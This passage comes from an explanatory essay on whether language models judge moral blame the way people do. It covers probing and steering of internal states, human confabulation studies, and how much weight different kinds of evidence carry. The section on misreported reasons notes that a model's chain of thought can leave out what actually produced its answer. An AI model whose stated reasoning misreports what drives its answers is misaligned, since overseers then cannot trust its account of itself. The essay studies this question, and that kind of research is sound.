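Here z is the internal state, a long list of numbers. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result into a probability p that the feature is present. For the stories based on classic research, the team tested each probe on a kind of scenario it had not been trained on. In the three larger models, the probes for deliberate action and duty were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes for foreknowledge were less accurate.

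A model may contain information that it doesn't use, so the team also changed the internal state:

z′ = z ± αv

The researchers took the direction v from the weights w after removing most of what w shares with the other features' probes, and α sets the size of the change. If blame depends on duty, adding the duty direction should raise blame and subtracting it should lower blame. A question counted as a success only if the answer moved as predicted whenever the scale left room for it. To pass, a feature had to succeed on significantly more than half of the questions when compared with no change, a random direction and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. Deliberate action and duty passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, when the change was made 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. The ability to prevent the outcome passed least often.

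This experiment comes much closer to testing an internal step than comparing ratings does. But just before a model answers "high", its internal state must already favor "high", and a probe might detect the coming answer instead of the feature. Suppose a model is about to answer "high" for 80% of people who acted deliberately and 20% of those who didn't. A probe that detected only the coming answer would correctly identify whether a person acted deliberately 80% of the time, and moving the state in the probe's direction would change the answer directly. Removing what the probes share reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, because it doesn't remove the direction of the answer itself. The models had also reasoned in writing before they answered, so their internal state may reflect what they had just written about the person.

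A component that changes a model's verdict on stealing medicine could respond to moral content, to any judgment about how people should behave, or just to certain words. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities in 14 open models by comparing moral cases with breaches of etiquette and imprudent acts. On a scale of moral content from 0 to 3, annotators rated the moral cases 2.8 on average and the others 0.2.

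Yu and colleagues also tested only whether each feature shifts judgments in the expected direction. The path model makes the more specific prediction that duty matters mainly when the harm was unintentional. Testing this would require stories that vary intention and duty independently, and a check of whether the duty direction has a larger effect in the unintentional versions. The researchers use the theories to choose features and predict the direction of their effects, and they don't claim that models share human processes.

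### People also misreport their reasons

A model's chain of thought can leave out what produced its answer, and so can a person's explanation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost, yet none mentioned position and almost all denied that it had mattered. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed moral statements people had just rated. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

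People also invent reasons after the fact, which is known as confabulation, so a model's doing so doesn't by itself show that it reasons differently from them. It isn't evidence that they reason alike either, because two systems can misreport quite different processes. The people who confabulated were explaining a judgment they had already made, while a model's chain of thought comes before its answer and can change it.

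Humans may also have no single process of moral judgment for a model to share. Cushman explains blame by two competing processes, and patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion judge some dilemmas differently from other people. Psychologists also disagree about whether moral judgment is a separate ability. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* describes the alternative, that it is one use of a general capacity for evaluating conduct.

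It would be fairer to check whether a model differs from a typical person by more than people differ from one another. That would require many ratings from each participant, enough to estimate how much intention, outcome and harm as a means matter to that individual. Fränken and colleagues' participants rated only two stories per condition, which is too few. Brotzeller and colleagues' participants each read one ending about Dr Bauer, so nobody knows whether some of them would have changed their ratings of helping as much as the models did. However, all five models' ratings changed in the same direction. If people's changes were equally likely to go either way, five people chosen at random would all see reporting as more helpful only about 3% of the time. Models trained on similar text aren't independent in that way, but the result still suggests that the models don't cover the range of human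 opinion.

### Which evidence says most about process

Differences between a model's answers and people's are usually more informative than matches. If a model and a person judge the same story differently, something in how they reached the judgment must differ, though it may only be a background belief, such as one about insurance fraud. Almost any process could produce the same verdict, so matching average verdicts are the weakest evidence that a model reasons as people do. A chain of thought adds little unless independent evidence shows that it describes what produced the answer. A well-fitting formula, such as the CNI model, summarises more of the answers, but different processes could still produce answers that fit it.

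Altered stories are more informative when a model using a shortcut would reach a different verdict from one reading carefully. Schröder and colleagues' results with small wording changes are strong evidence against human-like processing in the older models they tested. Comparing related judgments can reveal differences between models and people even when their verdicts agree. Wu and Dreher's evidence on attributed motives is fairly strong for the one story they used, but their evidence on how hostility affects judgments of character is weaker.

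Interventions inside a model can provide the strongest evidence about how it reasons, because they test whether a particular representation affects the answer. The evidence is stronger when the change is narrower. Layer patching removed the side-effect effect but replaced a large part of the model's computation. Yu and colleagues made a narrower change, which provides the best available evidence that something like deliberate action and duty affects how models assign blame. Their result would be more convincing if shifting the model's internal state toward deliberate action also made it say that the person had acted on purpose, and left its answers to unrelated questions unchanged.
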